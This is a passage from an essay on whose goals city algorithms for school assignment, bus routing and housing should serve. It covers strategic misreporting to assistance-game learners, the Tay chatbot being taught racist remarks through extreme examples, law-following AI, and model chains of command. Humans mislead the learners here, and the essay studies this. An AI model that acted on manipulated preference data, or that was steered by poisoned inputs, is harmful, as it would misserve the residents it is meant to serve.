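Under deferred acceptance, the method Boston uses to assign school seats, families can't gain by misreporting their rankings. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, because the guarantee assumes that each family cares only about its own child's school. A San Francisco parent who wants an integrated school also cares where other people's children go, so the guarantee doesn't cover that preference.

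AI researchers have found the same difficulty in programs that learn what people want. In an assistance game, a machine works for a person whose goals it doesn't know at first, and learns about them by watching what the person does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this model to a machine that works for several people and tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs. A person has no reason to mislead a machine that works only for them, since it shares their goals, but when it works for several people, each may have a reason to mislead it so that it favors their own goals.

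Say a transit program averages two residents' requests for the number of buses to outlying neighbourhoods. One asks for none, and the other wants four. An honest request would produce two buses, so the second resident asks for eight and gets four. In general, a person who knows the others' requests should ask for N times what they want, minus the total of the others' requests, where N is the number of people.

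Fickinger and colleagues built a program that finds the most effective way to mislead a standard learning method. In a small simulated world with two people, the second person did best by acting naturally when their tastes were similar, and by misleading the learning method when their tastes were very different. In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) point to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the public on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, partly by giving it extreme examples.

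The follow-up also gives a condition under which misleading the machine never pays. Suppose people's demonstrations have real consequences for themselves, and let β be how much those consequences matter to them compared with what the machine does later. In the simplest case, payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M. Pretending to want something else costs at least one point, which counts β times, and can gain at most M points from the machine. Honesty is therefore the best policy if

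β > M

This condition is demanding because, if payoffs run from 0 to 10, people's own results have to matter more than ten times as much as the city's later decision. Smaller stakes still help, though. In a vote with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences that give a voter some reason to be dishonest falls from a third when β is 0 to a ninth when β is 1.

Answering a survey has no direct consequences, so β is close to 0. A Boston parent who slightly preferred 8:30 to 8:00 could have exaggerated by giving 8:00 the lowest rating. Bus journeys and school applications are better evidence in this respect, because people have to live with the results. But people's choices also depend on their options. A San Francisco parent without a car applies to nearby schools, and nobody takes the bus in a neighbourhood without one. A program that learns from these choices is therefore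 more likely than one that learns from surveys to mistake a lack of options for a preference.

Watching what people choose also doesn't reveal how much they care. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a machine that learns only each person's favourite can keep making poor choices for a group no matter how long it watches, even if everyone is honest. If two residents slightly prefer one schedule and a third would lose a job over it, a machine that counts favourites will pick that schedule every time.

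Asking residents what they want is still worthwhile. But the theorems rule out a perfect automatic rule for turning their answers into an objective, so someone has to use judgement in interpreting them. That person needs authority to do so, which would again come from the council.

### The law as a limit

Perhaps the law can guide the program when the council and the residents don't. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes roles, particularly in government, should serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. Fear of prison may lead a human official to refuse an illegal order, but a program has no such fear, so its developers would have to make it refuse.

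Law appeals to a city because it is already the product of public argument. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* also points out that law, unlike morality, comes from a small set of recognized sources and has established ways to settle disputes about its meaning. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the growing research on building legal rules and methods into AI systems. It adds that lawmaking is, at least in principle, open to the public in a way that a company's private rules for its models are not.

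But most of what cities fight about is legal either way. Houston could lawfully have given 60% of its bus budget to ridership instead of 80%. Newham could lawfully have ranked families by need instead of waiting time. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues accept this and call the law a "lower bound", necessary but not sufficient for good behaviour.

The bound may also be looser than a city would like. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would not require an AI agent to follow every law a human must. It proposes starting with a core that includes constitutional and criminal law, and leaves open exactly which laws belong in it. City disputes are more often about grant conditions, local ordinances and duties to consult, so an agent that followed only the core could still cost a city its federal funding.

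Laws also change. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a program that follows the law gets a new target whenever a legislature amends the law. But in June 2026, a bus agency's program that followed the law would have dropped the test for unintentional discrimination as soon as the federal rule disappeared, unless the agency's board had adopted the test as its own policy. An instruction to follow the law would also have given a program in Los Angeles little guidance that summer, when the federal rules were in dispute.

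Supporters can answer that the law regulates how officials use their discretion, as well as prohibiting some actions. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws a lesson from US administrative law, the rules for government agencies. Legislators and judges usually know less than an agency about its subject, so the law makes the agency follow set procedures. The paper suggests that AI systems should similarly have to give reasons for their decisions. This could have helped in Boston. If the district had had to explain why five-year-olds should start school at 7:15, it would have had to admit that nothing in its objective counted against such an early start. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues caution, though, that current methods for explaining an AI system's outputs are often unreliable, so the reasons a program gives may not be the real ones.

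Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a list of harms and look for engineering that avoids them. Software can limit an agent's authority more firmly than a contract limits an employee's. If a bank declines any payment over $10,000, for instance, the agent can't make a larger one, however it interprets its instructions. They also found that the duties of loyalty and of avoiding conflicts of interest are missing from current alignment practice, and want developers to add them. These duties matter to a city that buys software. If a company sells a school district a routing program and also leases it buses, for example, the program shouldn't favour schedules that need more buses.

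This kind of loyalty protects the city from its contractors, but it doesn't settle whether the program should be loyal to the council, the agency or the children on the bus.

### Returning the choice to officials

Many of the people who build these programs would rather leave that decision to somebody else. Rider gave New York's fire department a trade-off parameter and let managers set it. The Stanford team showed San Francisco's school board how several policies scored on diversity, predictability and proximity. In this approach, the program finds the trade-off curve and officials pick a point on it.

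This keeps the value judgement with people who answer to voters. Before they decide, they can see how much distance each increase in diversity adds, without having to choose a weight or give up compromises like plan C.

However, whoever selects the options still steers the choice, and this gets worse as goals multiply. Suppose a program generates 1,000 plans whose scores on different goals are unrelated. On average, about 7 of the plans will lie on the trade-off curve with two goals, about 29 with three, and about 76 with four. When goals conflict, as they usually do in a city, the numbers are higher. No school board will read 76 plans, so an analyst will narrow them down to four or five, possibly using weights the board never sees.

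The analyst also decides what to measure, and a combined figure can hide a large difference between groups, as San Francisco's figure for Black and Latino children did.

People may also not know what they object to until they see a result. A trade-off curve based on the goals from Boston's consultation would have left out disruption, which eventually caused the plan to fail.

A city could partly remedy both problems by involving the public repeatedly while the plan is still a draft, as Ellen Goodman suggested after the dispute in Boston. If outsiders could also run the program, a parents' group or the NAACP could look for plans that the analysts had left out. Computing another draft is usually easier than withdrawing a schedule after 16 days.

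For repeated decisions, such as which ambulance to send to each call, officials would have to choose a rule from the curve in advance and revisit it periodically. If the school board's members rank plans A, B and C as they did above, each plan will lose a majority vote to one of the others however good the map is, and the chair will still decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes.

### Aligned with whom?

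These disagreements explain why it is hard to say whether a city's program is aligned. The economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit, whom Kolt cites, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it does what its operator wants, and social alignment if it serves the wider group of people it affects. A program that gave Los Angeles residents first claim on the flats their city had paid for might have excellent direct alignment with the city council, but it would serve someone sleeping just outside the city boundary very badly.

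In a private business, the gap between the two kinds of alignment mostly concerns outsiders, such as a factory's neighbours. Cities have a sizeable gap too, even though they are supposed to serve nearly everyone their programs affect, because the operator is usually one department with one job. An AI may give a transport office the fewer buses it wants but leave parents, who are also the city's principals, with a school day that ends at 1:15.

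LaCroix goes further and argues that alignment is always relative to a principal and always a matter of degree. For a sufficiently complex system, there is no further fact about whether it is aligned overall. The useful questions are whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that. LaCroix concludes that engineers can't solve the problem permanently, and that institutions have to manage it through procedures for setting objectives, evaluating results and letting affected people contest them.

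Requiring anyone who calls a system "aligned" to name the principal makes the claim easier to check, though arguably it also makes the claim too easy to make, since any system is aligned with somebody. In Boston in December 2017, the schedule was aligned with the goals that the School Committee had adopted but not with Jovani Fox's working day.

LaCroix also predicts that alignment gets harder as a system becomes more general, spreads to more settings and affects a more diverse group of people. The protein-folding program AlphaFold was comparatively easy to align because it had a narrow, well-defined goal and few people with conflicting interests in it. City programs help separate these factors because they are about as narrow as AlphaFold but affect people who want different things. Boston used closely related programs from the same researchers to set school bus routes and school start times.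 It kept the routes, which cut costs without changing anyone's school day, but had to drop the start times. Boston is only one city, but its experience suggests that disagreement among the people affected can cause trouble even when the task is narrow.

### What the rules for language models cover

Cities are likely to give more of this work to general-purpose language models, which come with published rules about whose instructions prevail. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets out a "chain of command". In the 2025 version, OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then instructions from the user. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the model should generally follow the later one. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues observe that this still leaves hard questions about which rules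 or values should take priority.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a similar structure. In the version published in January 2026, Claude's principals are Anthropic, operators (the businesses and others who build on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, although the order isn't strict. Operators can't turn Claude against their users' basic interests. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues note that Anthropic's original constitution contained conflicting values with little guidance on reconciling them, and that Anthropic tried to fix this in the revised version.

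Both documents rank people by their role in setting up or using the software, which may not match their rank in the city. Suppose a housing department hires a company to build an assistant on one of these models, and a council member logs in to use it. The company is the developer or operator and the council member is a user, so the company's instructions generally prevail, even though the council member's probably would under the city charter.

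Disagreement among users is harder still. If one planner asks for more ridership and another later asks for more coverage in the same conversation, OpenAI's rule about later instructions would favour the second planner. That rule makes sense when one person has changed their mind, but not when two people disagree. Anthropic's approach is closer to what a divided organization needs. An operator can tell Claude that different users have authority over different matters, for example that one is in charge of design and another of resources. This would help a city that has already divided up the authority, but not one where two officials both claim the same decision.

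Anthropic directly addresses only its own internal disputes. If a group within the company tried to bypass its official processes for training and overseeing Claude, Claude should not treat that group as a legitimate principal. A city could write a similar rule into its own instructions. It could list the policies that the council has formally adopted, state who may change each one, and tell the model to give officials options whenever no adopted policy covers a choice. Someone would have to keep the list up to date, though, and in Los Angeles between June and October 2026, nobody could have been sure which body to list as in charge of the housing ranking.
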